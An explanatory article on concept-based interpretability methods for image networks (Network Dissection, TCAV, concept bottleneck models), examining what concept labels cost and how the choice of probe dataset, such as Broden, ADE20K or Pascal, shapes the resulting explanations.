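# Labelled data in concept-based interpretability: what it costs and how it shapes the results

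## What concept-based methods need from labelled data

Concept-based interpretability methods explain neural networks in words people already use. A neural network that sorts photographs turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer and computes its answer from the last list. These numbers have no names, so a concept-based method links some of them to a concept (a property, part or object that people can name, such as "striped", "bed" or "bone spur") and then measures how that concept relates to the network's answer. The result is a statement such as "stripes make this network more likely to answer 'zebra'".

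The common alternative to concept-based methods is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the answer for one photograph. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat pictures, one with brighter ears in its heat map than the other. Nobody can tell from these maps how much ears matter to the answer "cat" in general, because each map covers a single image. The viewer also has to guess which property of the bright region influenced the answer.

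*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, defines a concept as anything that natural language can describe and that someone can attach to an image, or to a patch of one, as an additional label. To link anything inside a network to the word "striped", someone has to supply images and record which of them show stripes. Each record that a concept is present or absent is a concept label. Methods differ a good deal in how many labels they need and what kind.

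### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examines whether single units of an image network (loosely, its neurons) detect things that have names. For each image, a unit in a convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of numbers called an activation map, with high values where the unit responds strongly. If the high values fall on table lamps and hardly anywhere else, it is fair to call the unit a "lamp detector".

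The check requires a probe dataset, a set of concept-labelled images that researchers run through a trained network in order to explain it. Bau and colleagues assembled one called Broden, in which most concepts come with masks that mark exactly which pixels show them. The procedure for a unit $k$ and a concept $c$ is then:

1. Run every image $x$ through the network and collect the unit's activation map.
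2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the mask and keep the pixels at or above the threshold. These form the unit's active region, $M_k(x)$.
4. Compare the active region with the concept's mask, $L_c(x)$, by their intersection over union:

$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

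The numerator is the number of pixels in both the active region and the mask, and the denominator is the number in at least one of them. Suppose that over the whole dataset a unit's active region covers 1,000 pixels, the lamp masks cover 3,000, and the two share 400. The union is 3,600 pixels, so the score is 0.11. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector when its score exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they assign the unit the highest-scoring one. This threshold is low and somewhat arbitrary, though they report that other thresholds change the number of detectors without changing how networks rank.

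The sums include only images that have at least one label in the same category as the concept. Otherwise, an image that nobody labelled for texture would count as an image without stripes.

Network Dissection trains nothing, so practically all the human effort it needs goes into the masks. The masks also limit what it can find, since a unit that responds to something outside the labelled vocabulary scores badly even if a person can easily see what it responds to. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and its effect is visible in their test with human raters. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the names the method assigned. In the first layer, they accepted 82% of the names people had written but only 37% of the method's, because the dataset had too few colour and texture concepts to fit what those units respond to.

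### Testing with concept activation vectors

A concept may be spread over many units, and a network may detect a concept without its answer depending on it. Kim and colleagues addressed both problems with a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). An analyst gathers photographs that show a concept, such as striped objects, and a second set of random photographs. The network converts both sets into activations at some layer $l$, and a linear classifier learns a flat boundary that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

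The next step asks what a small move in this direction does to the network's score for a class $k$, such as "zebra". Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of image $x$ at the layer, and $h_{l,k}$ for the part of the network that turns them into the class score. The sensitivity is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

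A positive value means that making the activations slightly more "striped" raises the zebra score for that image. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which this holds:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of images in } X_k \text{ with a positive sensitivity}}{\text{number of all images in } X_k}$$

A score of 0.9 would mean that the nudge towards stripes helps in nine out of ten zebra pictures, while a score near 0.5 would mean that it has no consistent effect.

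TCAV needs only a few labels, each for a whole image. Kim and colleagues obtained results with 30 images from a search engine. The images of the class being explained, such as zebras, already carry their class label. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) observes that concept images are harder to obtain than random images, which anyone can draw from large unlabelled collections.

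Any set of photographs yields a vector, even a set chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector against many different random batches, typically 500, and discard a concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. This screens out meaningless directions, but not those that represent something other than the concept they are named after. If every "striped" photograph happens to show a shirt, the vector may well represent shirts, and its scores may still be stable.

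### Concept bottleneck models

Network Dissection and TCAV both examine a network after it has been trained. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the older idea of building concepts into the network during training. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The first, $g$, takes an image $x$ and predicts the values of a fixed list of concepts. The second, $f$, predicts the answer from those values alone. In one of the paper's two applications, the image is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten clinical features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is an arthritis severity grade.

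If $f$ is a plain weighted sum, the explanation is how much each concept contributed to a given answer, as shown by the weights. A user can also correct a wrong concept and let the answer change, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention. When they filled in the true values of two concepts per x-ray, the typical error in the grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Each training example is a triple: the image $x$, its vector of concept labels $c$, and the answer $y$. One way to train the model is to minimise a joint loss, summed over examples $i$ and concepts $j$:

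$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})); y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}); c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

Here $L_Y$ penalises wrong answers, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the concept labels drop out and an ordinary network remains. As it grows very large, the result approaches a model that learns the concepts first and the answer afterwards. Labels help only if they carry enough weight. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the x-ray model ended up with concepts so poorly aligned to the real ones that correcting them slightly *increased* its error. (The same value worked for a model of bird species, so there is no safe setting to copy.)

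A CBM needs far more labels than TCAV because every training image must have a value for every concept. The x-ray collection has 36,369 images and ten concepts, so it needs more than 360,000 values. Koh and colleagues call this a drawback, although the finished model needs no concept labels when it is in use. They also give a reason to collect the labels. The bottleneck models gave the wrong value for bird concepts 3% of the time, compared with 9% when a linear classifier similar to TCAV's was used to recover the concepts from an ordinary network after training.

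### Pixels, images and classes

A pixel-level label marks the pixels that show a concept, such as a lamp. Network Dissection uses these labels for objects and parts. An image-level label applies to the whole image, as when a radiologist records that an x-ray shows a bone spur or an analyst labels a photograph "striped". A class-level label applies to every image in a category. If the class "crow" is labelled as having black wings, every image of a crow gets that label, even if the wings are out of sight.

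Detailed labels can be converted into coarser ones, but not the reverse. A lamp mask implies that the image contains a lamp, and a vote over the labels of many crow photographs gives a statement about crows in general, but a mask cannot be computed from that statement.

Datasets differ in annotation scope, which is the number of concepts and images labelled and the level of detail, and in annotation quality, which is how often the labels are right and how far annotators agree. Improving one can worsen the other, as happened with the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. Crowd workers had labelled each photograph individually, with many mistakes, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph the result. The vote removes scattered errors, but it also removes detail about individual birds and introduces a systematic error wherever a bird differs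 from what is typical of its species.

Properties are harder to label than objects. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016), a survey, notes that annotators perceive attributes differently and disagree noticeably even on whether one is present. Poor labels may then harm the models trained on them. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) starts from the finding that CBMs often predict a concept from irrelevant parts of the image. It suggests that the cause may be inaccurate labels or an unclear link between concept and image, for instance when two concepts always occur together. If black wings and black tails always appear together in the photographs, the training signal for the two concepts is identical even when every label is correct. Photographs that show one without the other would help, but more annotators would not.

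### What labels cost

A first estimate of the price of a set of concept labels is a product of five terms:

$$\text{cost} = \text{images} \times \text{concepts} \times \text{annotators per label} \times \text{seconds per judgement} \times \text{wage}$$

with the wage expressed per second. Take an invented dataset of 1,000 photographs, 100 for each of ten animal species, and a list of 20 concepts. Three people judge every label, each judgement takes two seconds, and the wage is 12 dollars an hour. That makes 60,000 judgements, or a little over 33 hours, or 400 dollars.

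Now ask about species instead of photographs. The first term drops from 1,000 to ten and the bill drops to 4 dollars. The saving is always the average number of images per class, here a factor of 100, as long as the judgements take equally long. (They may not. If each one needed 30 seconds with a field guide, the bill would be 60 dollars, which is still cheap.) Masks go the other way. Suppose each photograph shows five of the 20 concepts and a mask takes 79.2 seconds to draw:

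| Level of label | Judgements | Seconds each | Hours | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 600 | 2 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Image | 60,000 | 2 | 33.3 | 400 |
| Pixel | 15,000 masks | 79.2 | 330 | 3,960 |

The labels bought for 4 dollars contain no information about differences within a species. All 100 zebra photographs get the same 20 values, so a model can score perfectly on the concept labels just by recognising the species.

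The times in the example are realistic. *Omni-DETR* (2022) puts a yes-or-no label at about one second per category per image. In *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026), 187 annotators assessing building damage in aerial images took a median of 1.3 to 2 seconds per building outline, depending on the type of image. The 79.2 seconds per mask comes from *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021), which derives it from the labelling of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Clicking on the object is a quick compromise. In *What's the Point* (2015), crowd workers needed 22.1 seconds per image to cover 20 kinds of object this way, less than a tenth of the time for full masks. *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) estimates from such timings that about eight hours of work yields image-level labels for 1,464 images or pixel-level labels for 122.

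A small cost per label adds up when there are many concepts. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) had 91 categories and rejected asking 91 separate questions about every image as "prohibitively expensive". It arranged the questions in a hierarchy so that annotators could rule out many categories at once. It also raised the number of workers per image, the third term of the formula, to eight at this stage.

The wage is the easiest term to get wrong, because it leaves out overheads. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) had crowd workers relabel the COCO images for 2 dollars per batch of 20, or 9.92 dollars an hour at the median speed. The platform charged a further 20%. The study also rejected and reposted 365 batches to get 4,140 acceptable ones.

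There they paid only for approved work. Where that is impossible, unusable answers raise the cost of each usable example. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret the word "they", 23 of 41 crowd workers were too inattentive for their answers to count, but all 41 had to be paid. This raised the price of 100 usable examples from a nominal 40.98 dollars to 93.33, more than the 68.75 dollars that carefully recruited students cost. The task used sentences rather than images, but the same calculation applies to image labelling.

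When experts do the labelling, their wages can make up most of the cost, though Koh and colleagues mention two factors that can reduce it. A doctor who has to examine an x-ray anyway can add concept labels with little extra effort. Concept labels can also reduce the number of images needed. One of their bottleneck models, trained on about a quarter of the x-rays, graded arthritis about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them.

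### Why answers alone are not enough

Training a bottleneck model only on answers, which the task already supplies, would be far cheaper than also labelling concepts, but the concepts may then form wrongly without anyone noticing. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving model with a fixed rule: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. During training, the model's "red light" concept comes to respond to pedestrians as well. Every decision is still correct, since both call for a stop, but the explanation "the car stopped because of a red light" is false whenever there is a pedestrian and no red light. The paper calls this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the model reaches right answers using concepts that do not match their names. The mistake can become dangerous if someone reuses the concepts under another rule, such as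 one that lets an emergency vehicle pass a red light when no pedestrian is in the way.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that if a model learns only that two images of handwritten digits add up to 10, nine pairs of digits fit, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. The sum alone doesn't determine which pair is correct. One labelled image per digit is enough to resolve the ambiguity.

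Sometimes the task is enough to determine the concepts without concept labels. Suppose a model applies the same function to every digit image, and its training data include two threes with the sum 6. The only value that fits a three is then 3. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained a CBM on such sums with no concept labels, and it recovered the digits with a concept F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

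Bortolotti and colleagues then made the answers less informative by asking only whether the sum was odd or even. The CBM still scored 0.90 on the answers, but only 0.09 on the concepts. A model can solve this task by treating every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, so it doesn't need to identify individual digits. On Clevr, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, the scores were 0.99 for answers and 0.19 for concepts. Before scoring the concepts, they matched each learned concept to the true concept it fitted best, so swapped names don't explain the low scores. Task accuracy can be evidence that the concepts are right only when a single interpretation of the concepts solves the task, and few practical tasks come with a proof of that.

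A CBM learns the rule as well as the concepts, so it is more vulnerable to shortcuts than the driving model, whose rule is fixed. For the odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the model has to learn the rule.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but only a partial one. In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues removed every pair in which an even digit comes before an odd one from the training data, then tested on exactly those pairs. The score was 0.01 without concept labels and 0.40 with labels for all concepts. It reached 0.97 only when they also trained the second part of the model directly on true concepts and answers. Marconato and colleagues add that, in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut takes labelled examples of every *combination* of concepts. The invented animal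 dataset has 20 yes-or-no concepts, so it would need examples of 1,048,576 combinations, but it has only 1,000 photographs.

Labelled concepts can also suffer from leakage, where the predicted value of a concept carries information about the answer beyond what the concept means. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrates this on a synthetic task in which the true concepts predict the answer with 74.5% accuracy. A bottleneck model trained on those concepts reached 95.9%, because the exact values of its concept predictions also carried other details of the input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the parts of the image that predicted concepts depend on did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

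The reason to train with concept labels is that training without them usually leaves the meaning of the concepts to chance, though labels do not guarantee that meaning either. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes the choice as a trade of trust and control against human effort. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) notes that expert labels are expensive to collect and seldom available, so many applications have little choice but to do without them. Some researchers therefore now take the labels from models trained on images and text, or look for concepts without labels and name them afterwards.

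## Broden: scene images labelled pixel by pixel

Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"), the probe dataset behind Network Dissection, has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. Bau and colleagues assembled it from five existing collections. ADE20K, a set of indoor and outdoor scene photographs, supplied labels for scenes, objects and parts of objects. Pascal-Context added more objects and Pascal-Part more parts, both on photographs from an older object-recognition benchmark. OpenSurfaces supplied materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplied textures such as "chequered". People labelled every category by hand except colour, for which a program gave each pixel one of eleven common colour names.

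The collections had different names for the same things, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms until each concept matched one English word. They dropped positional distinctions, such as "left" and "top", and ignored 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". Finally, they kept only labels with at least ten sample images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and "black".

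Merging and the ten-sample rule removed most of the names. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports 2,693 names for objects and 476 for parts in ADE20K alone, while Broden has 584 objects and 234 parts across all its sources. Most kinds of things are rare in photographs of scenes, and a few common objects make up most of the labelled regions. Late in the labelling of ADE20K, a new kind of object still appeared about once every 300 regions. Much of the work of naming rare things is therefore missing from Broden.

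### How many examples each concept has

| Category | Concepts | Source | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | Generated by program | 59,250 |

These categories add up to 1,376 concepts, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) lists the same counts with a total of 1,197. The most likely reason is that some words appear in more than one category. MIT CSAIL, which hosts ADE20K, gives the example of "door", which is an object in a room but a part of a car.

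The average colour appears in 94% of all images, so recording that an image contains black adds almost no information unless the record also shows which pixels are black. The average scene, by contrast, appears in 38 images, or 0.06%.

For Network Dissection, though, pixels matter more than images. About 30,000 of Broden's images come from the two collections with object labels. With the threshold at 0.5% of positions, a typical unit's active region in those images covers as many pixels as 149 whole photographs. Now take an object that appears in ten images and fills a tenth of each. Its masks add up to one whole photograph. Even if the unit responds to every one of those pixels, the intersection over union can't exceed 1/149, or 0.007, and the method requires 0.04. The object would have to appear in about 60 images to have any chance. (This assumes images of equal size and a unit that is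 about as active in these images as in the rest.)

A scene label covers the whole image, so an average scene with 38 images could in principle score 0.38. The ten-sample minimum is enough for scenes, but it also includes small, rare objects that the method has almost no chance of finding. A concept may be missing from a network's list of detectors because it has too few labelled pixels.

### The work behind ADE20K

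One person, Adela Barriuso, labelled ADE20K. She owned a clothing shop in Palma de Mallorca, had no training in computer vision, and drew the outlines between customers. *Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012) describes her earlier work on the SUN database, one of the sources of ADE20K's images. By then she had outlined and named more than 250,000 objects.

Much of the difficulty lay in the names. There was no fixed list of objects, so Barriuso had to invent a vocabulary and then stick to it. She wrote the English words in notebooks, first in order of use and later by topic, such as "Kitchen" or "Tools". The word "screen" already meant a computer screen, so she introduced "folding screen", "shower screen" and "movie screen". She also made rules:

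- She never labelled reflections in a mirror, or anything behind a closed window or a cabinet's glass door.
- A window hidden completely by a curtain was a "curtain".
- Flowers in a pot were a "plant", but cut flowers in a jar were "flowers".
- Each wall of a room was a separate object.

Barriuso was not sure that all of these rules were right, but thought she needed some criteria. When such labels are used to explain a network, a unit that responds to bottles gets no credit for bottles behind glass, and those pixels count against it. She also tended to skip pictures full of things she couldn't name, including some of laboratories, and admitted that this was "a bad thing to do". Concepts from such places are then missing because she skipped the pictures, regardless of how often the concepts occur.

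There seems to be no published total of Barriuso's hours, but we can estimate it roughly. In *LabelMe*, Torralba, Russell and Yuen (2010) timed people who used the same online drawing tool over about eight months and added 86,828 objects in 458.4 hours, or about 19 seconds per object. The version of ADE20K that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues describe has 25,210 images with an average of 19.5 objects each, which would take about 2,600 hours at that rate. They also report that Barriuso drew 29 regions per image, which would raise the estimate to 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. At the 12 dollars an hour assumed earlier for the invented animal dataset, the work would cost between 31,000 and 46,000 dollars.

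The true figure is probably higher, because the timings leave out the time people spent looking at a picture or correcting old outlines, and any object that took more than 100 seconds. At COCO's 79.2 seconds per mask, the objects alone would take 10,800 hours. Barriuso's experience probably made her faster than most, but she was also more thorough.

### How consistent the labels are

To check consistency, Zhou and colleagues had Barriuso label 61 randomly chosen images a second time, six months after the first. On average, 82.4% of the pixels got the same label. The rest fell into three types of error:

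| Type of disagreement | Mean share of pixels | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Outline drawn differently | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| Different name for the same thing | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| Object missing from one version | 5.9% | 2.6% |

The means are nearly equal, but the medians differ because naming errors are rare in most images and very large in a few. In one image, Barriuso labelled the same large area "snow" the first time and "ground" the second.

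Two experienced outside annotators then labelled 20 of the pictures. Their labels differed from Barriuso's on 58.5% and 75% of the pixels. For the annotator who differed less, missing objects accounted for 35.8 percentage points, names for 14.9 and outlines for 7.9. The outsiders drew an average of 16 regions per image. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that a single expert produces better labels than a crowd. It is good evidence that Barriuso was more thorough, but weaker evidence that her names were better, because the comparison treats her vocabulary as the correct one, and an outsider who writes "car" where she wrote "truck" isn't necessarily wrong.

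*ATLANTIS* (2021), a dataset of scenes with water, shows the same pattern. Three annotators relabelled 52 images, many of them chosen because they were difficult. They matched the approved labels on 90% to 95% of pixels in images they had labelled before, but on only 79% to 84% across all 52 images. People agree with themselves more than with each other, so one annotator's dataset will look consistent even where another careful person would have labelled it differently.

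Labelling errors of this size have little effect on Network Dissection's results. The *ATLANTIS* annotators reached a mean intersection over union of 0.73 to 0.76 on images they had labelled themselves, and a unit needs only 0.04 to count as a detector. The choice of images and the list of concept names can distort the results much more.

### The same network explained twice

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one network using two different probe datasets. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and was trained on the 1.6 million photographs in Places365. Both probe datasets were parts of Broden, one with 19,733 images from ADE20K and the other with 10,103 from Pascal. The network was the same in both runs, so a method that measured only the network should have given much the same explanation.

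The first comparison used a simple method that predicts the network's answer from an image's true concept labels, using a weighted sum with as few concepts as possible. With ADE20K, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. The two lists agreed more for "bedroom", where "bed" came first in both, but the concepts after it were all different.

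Network Dissection gave 123 neurons a label with both datasets. In 60 cases the two labels were very different, according to the main text. The appendix puts the number at 69 and lists them all. Some examples, with the intersection over union in brackets:

| Neuron | Label from ADE20K | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
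| 172 | car (0.055) | bus (0.101) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the labels for neurons 9 and 386 as agreeing and those for the other three as very different. Counting "car" and "bus" as very different is harsh, since a neuron that responds to vehicles could be given both labels. The disagreement between "pool table" and "horse" is much harder to explain.

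A neuron might respond to two unrelated things, with each dataset revealing one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by scoring each of the 69 neurons on both of its labels in both datasets. Only seven scored above 0.04 for both labels, so the researchers conclude that neurons with several meanings don't explain the result.

The check has a gap in 18 of the 69 cases, where the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane" or "train" and scores 0.0 on ADE20K. Elsewhere in the same list, the ADE20K names for these things are "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train", so ADE20K probably has no masks under the Pascal names and would give a zero whatever the neuron responds to. The two datasets still disagree about neuron 257, because "autobus" was available on ADE20K and scored lower than "tent". But the count of seven neurons that respond to both things is less certain.

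For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a concept activation vector on each dataset for 32 concepts found in both, such as "ceiling" and "chair". They then measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The mean was 0.087, as the paper's table reports; the average of 0.078 given in its text is the median. The highest similarity, for "ceiling", was only 0.267, and the similarity for "rock" was slightly negative.

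A cosine of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. In the network's layer of 512 neurons, the angle between two random directions would typically be about half as far from 90 degrees, so the vectors are related, but only weakly. Each vector still performed well on its own dataset. On average, an image with the concept ranked above one without it 92% of the time on ADE20K and 88% on Pascal.

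Two very different directions can both separate images with chairs from images without them, because the activations of different neurons rise and fall together. The low similarity therefore doesn't prove that either vector is wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but not the TCAV scores that a user would read. They also don't report the similarity between two vectors trained on separate halves of one dataset, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from swapping datasets and how much from ordinary variation in training.

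### Why the datasets disagree

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the mix of images, including each concept's base rate, the share of images that contain it. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images (about 1,200 photographs) but only 0.5% of the ADE20K images (about 100). "Dog" was one of the main concepts for the scene "corn field" with Pascal, but not with ADE20K. The network is not given concept labels, so the method can only record which concepts are present when the network predicts "corn field". If many outdoor photographs in a dataset contain dogs, "dog" can help predict the network's output without influencing it. ADE20K has too few dogs for either this pattern or any real effect of dogs to show up.

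Base rates can't be the whole explanation. "Chair" was important for "legislative chamber" with ADE20K but not with Pascal, though its base rates in the two datasets are close (16.7% and 13.5%). The photographs also differ. ADE20K's images of bedrooms show the whole room, while Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room, so a method can't find that lamps matter to "bedroom" if the lamps are outside the frame.

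Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how far each dataset is from the network's training images. They kept the network's internal features, reset its last layer, and retrained that layer on the probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions with ADE20K and 63.7% with Pascal. An explanation built only from labelled concepts has less information than these features, so they treat the figures as upper limits on how much of the network's behaviour each dataset can explain. For a bird classifier probed with test photographs from the collection it was trained on, the limit was 89.3%.

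More images of the same kind would not solve this. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that the concept with the best score on a probe dataset is close to the best available concept for a neuron, within a margin that depends on the number of concepts and how quickly the score converges with more images. The proof assumes that the probe images are independent draws from the distribution of interest, so it limits the error from having too few images but not the error from having images of the wrong things. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation holds only for images like those in the probe dataset.

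### Concepts that are harder to learn than scenes

An explanation such as "bedroom, because of the bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and then uses it to recognise the bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that the bed should then be easier to learn than the bedroom. To test this, they passed the probe images through a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, and trained a linear classifier for each concept on the network's features. They compared the results with how well the original classifiers recognised their classes.

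Their measure is normalised average precision. A classifier ranks all images by how strongly they seem to show a concept. Precision is the share of images above some cut-off that really do show it, and average precision summarises this over all cut-offs. Rare concepts get lower precision automatically, so the normalised version calculates it as if every concept had the same base rate $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

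Here $R$ is the share of images with the concept that score above the cut-off, and $F$ is the share of images without it that do. For scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues set $\pi$ to 1/365, one over the number of classes. This low base rate makes high precision hard to achieve. A classifier that finds 80% of the images with beds and wrongly flags 1% of the others has a precision of 0.18. With a base rate of 10%, the same classifier would have a precision of 0.90.

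The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On CUB, the collection of bird photographs used to train concept bottleneck models, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

The explanations might still have relied on the easier concepts, so Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at ten scenes and the five concepts that a method called interpretable basis decomposition chose as most important for each. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they explained, including at least one for every scene. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

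Ramaswamy and colleagues don't claim that the network ignores these concepts, but they do call learnability a necessary condition for a correct explanation. There are several reasons to doubt even this weaker claim, at least if "learnable" means easier to learn than the class.

The comparison is uneven. The scene classifier had about 4,400 photographs per class and could adjust all its layers, while a concept could enter the test with just over ten positive images, and its classifier could adjust only a final weighted sum. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how few labels the concepts had. Whether a concept looks easy or hard also depends on the measure. The vector for "painting" ranked an image with a painting above one without it 94.8% of the time on ADE20K, but the concept's normalised average precision was only 10.5%.

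Even in a fair comparison, a class can be easier to recognise than any of the clues a network uses to identify it. Suppose a network has five independent clues to whether a room is a bathroom, each right 70% of the time, and goes with the majority. It will be right 84% of the time using only those five clues. A faint or partial signal for "bathtub" can contribute in the same way.

Bau and colleagues also found direct evidence that scene networks form concepts they weren't trained to recognise. A network trained only on the names of scenes had units that respond to lamps, heads and stairways. In a 2020 study, they examined whether the network's answer causally depends on such units. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a similar test, which is to generate two versions of an image, with and without the concept, and see whether the prediction changes.

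A weaker version of their argument is sound. If nobody can recover a concept from a network's activations, even with plenty of examples, there is little reason to believe an explanation that includes it. In one of the ten scenes, a method attributed "physics laboratory" to bicycles and sewing machines, so it was evidently picking up coincidences.

### How many concepts people can use

Network Dissection compares each unit with all 1,197 concepts. To find out how many concepts a person can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 crowd workers at 12 dollars an hour, about 800 dollars in total. Each participant saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked those present in each one. The study page added up the weights of the ticked concepts for each of four possible scenes, and the participant guessed which scene the network had predicted. A separate group saw ten example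 photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Participants | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 s | none asked | 60.0% |

The third figure in each row is recall, the share of the concepts present that participants ticked. For the concept groups, a guess counts as right in the last column if the participant's ticks gave the predicted scene the highest score. Someone who ticked every concept correctly would have scored 100%, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which the explanation, given the true labels, matched the network's prediction. Random guessing among four scenes would give 25%. The concepts helped somewhat, but hardly more than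 ten photographs, which took less time. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points.

When asked how many concepts they would prefer in an explanation, given that more concepts made it more accurate, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. These answers are the main support for the paper's "upper bound" of 32 concepts. The guessing task doesn't show a limit at 32, since accuracy was flat from 8 to 32 concepts and nobody did the task with 64. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that developers looking for faults in a model might accept longer explanations.

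Ticking the concepts in a photograph is image-level annotation, so the study's results apply to labelling as much as to reading explanations. Longer lists make each label quicker to produce but worse. Including the time for the guess, people spent about 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 concepts and 1.4 seconds with 32, while recall fell from 72% to 57%. At 1.4 seconds each, checking all 1,197 of Broden's concepts would take 28 minutes per photograph, and many of the answers would be wrong. Barriuso avoided that problem by naming whatever she saw, but this left the vocabulary open.

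### Better probe datasets and what else exists

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training images, concepts that are easier to learn than the classes, and no more than 32 concepts per explanation. They consider only the last recommendation easy to follow. Few large datasets have concept labels, so researchers mostly have to use Broden or CUB, whatever their network was trained on.

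Filtering by learnability can also remove relevant concepts and keep irrelevant ones. For "indoor store", the five main concepts were shanties, patty, bookcase, shelf and cup. Only "shanties" was easier to learn than the scene, so the rule would keep it and discard "shelf". For "kitchen", the rule would leave no concepts.

Matching the training images is more promising, and labelling only a sample of them would keep the work manageable. At ADE20K's 19.5 objects per image and 19 seconds per object, outlining the objects in a random sample of 10,000 Places365 photographs would take about 1,000 hours, compared with about 165,000 hours for all 1.6 million. The sample would have the right mix of scenes. Rare concepts would remain a problem, because at ADE20K's base rate the sample would include about 50 photographs of dogs.

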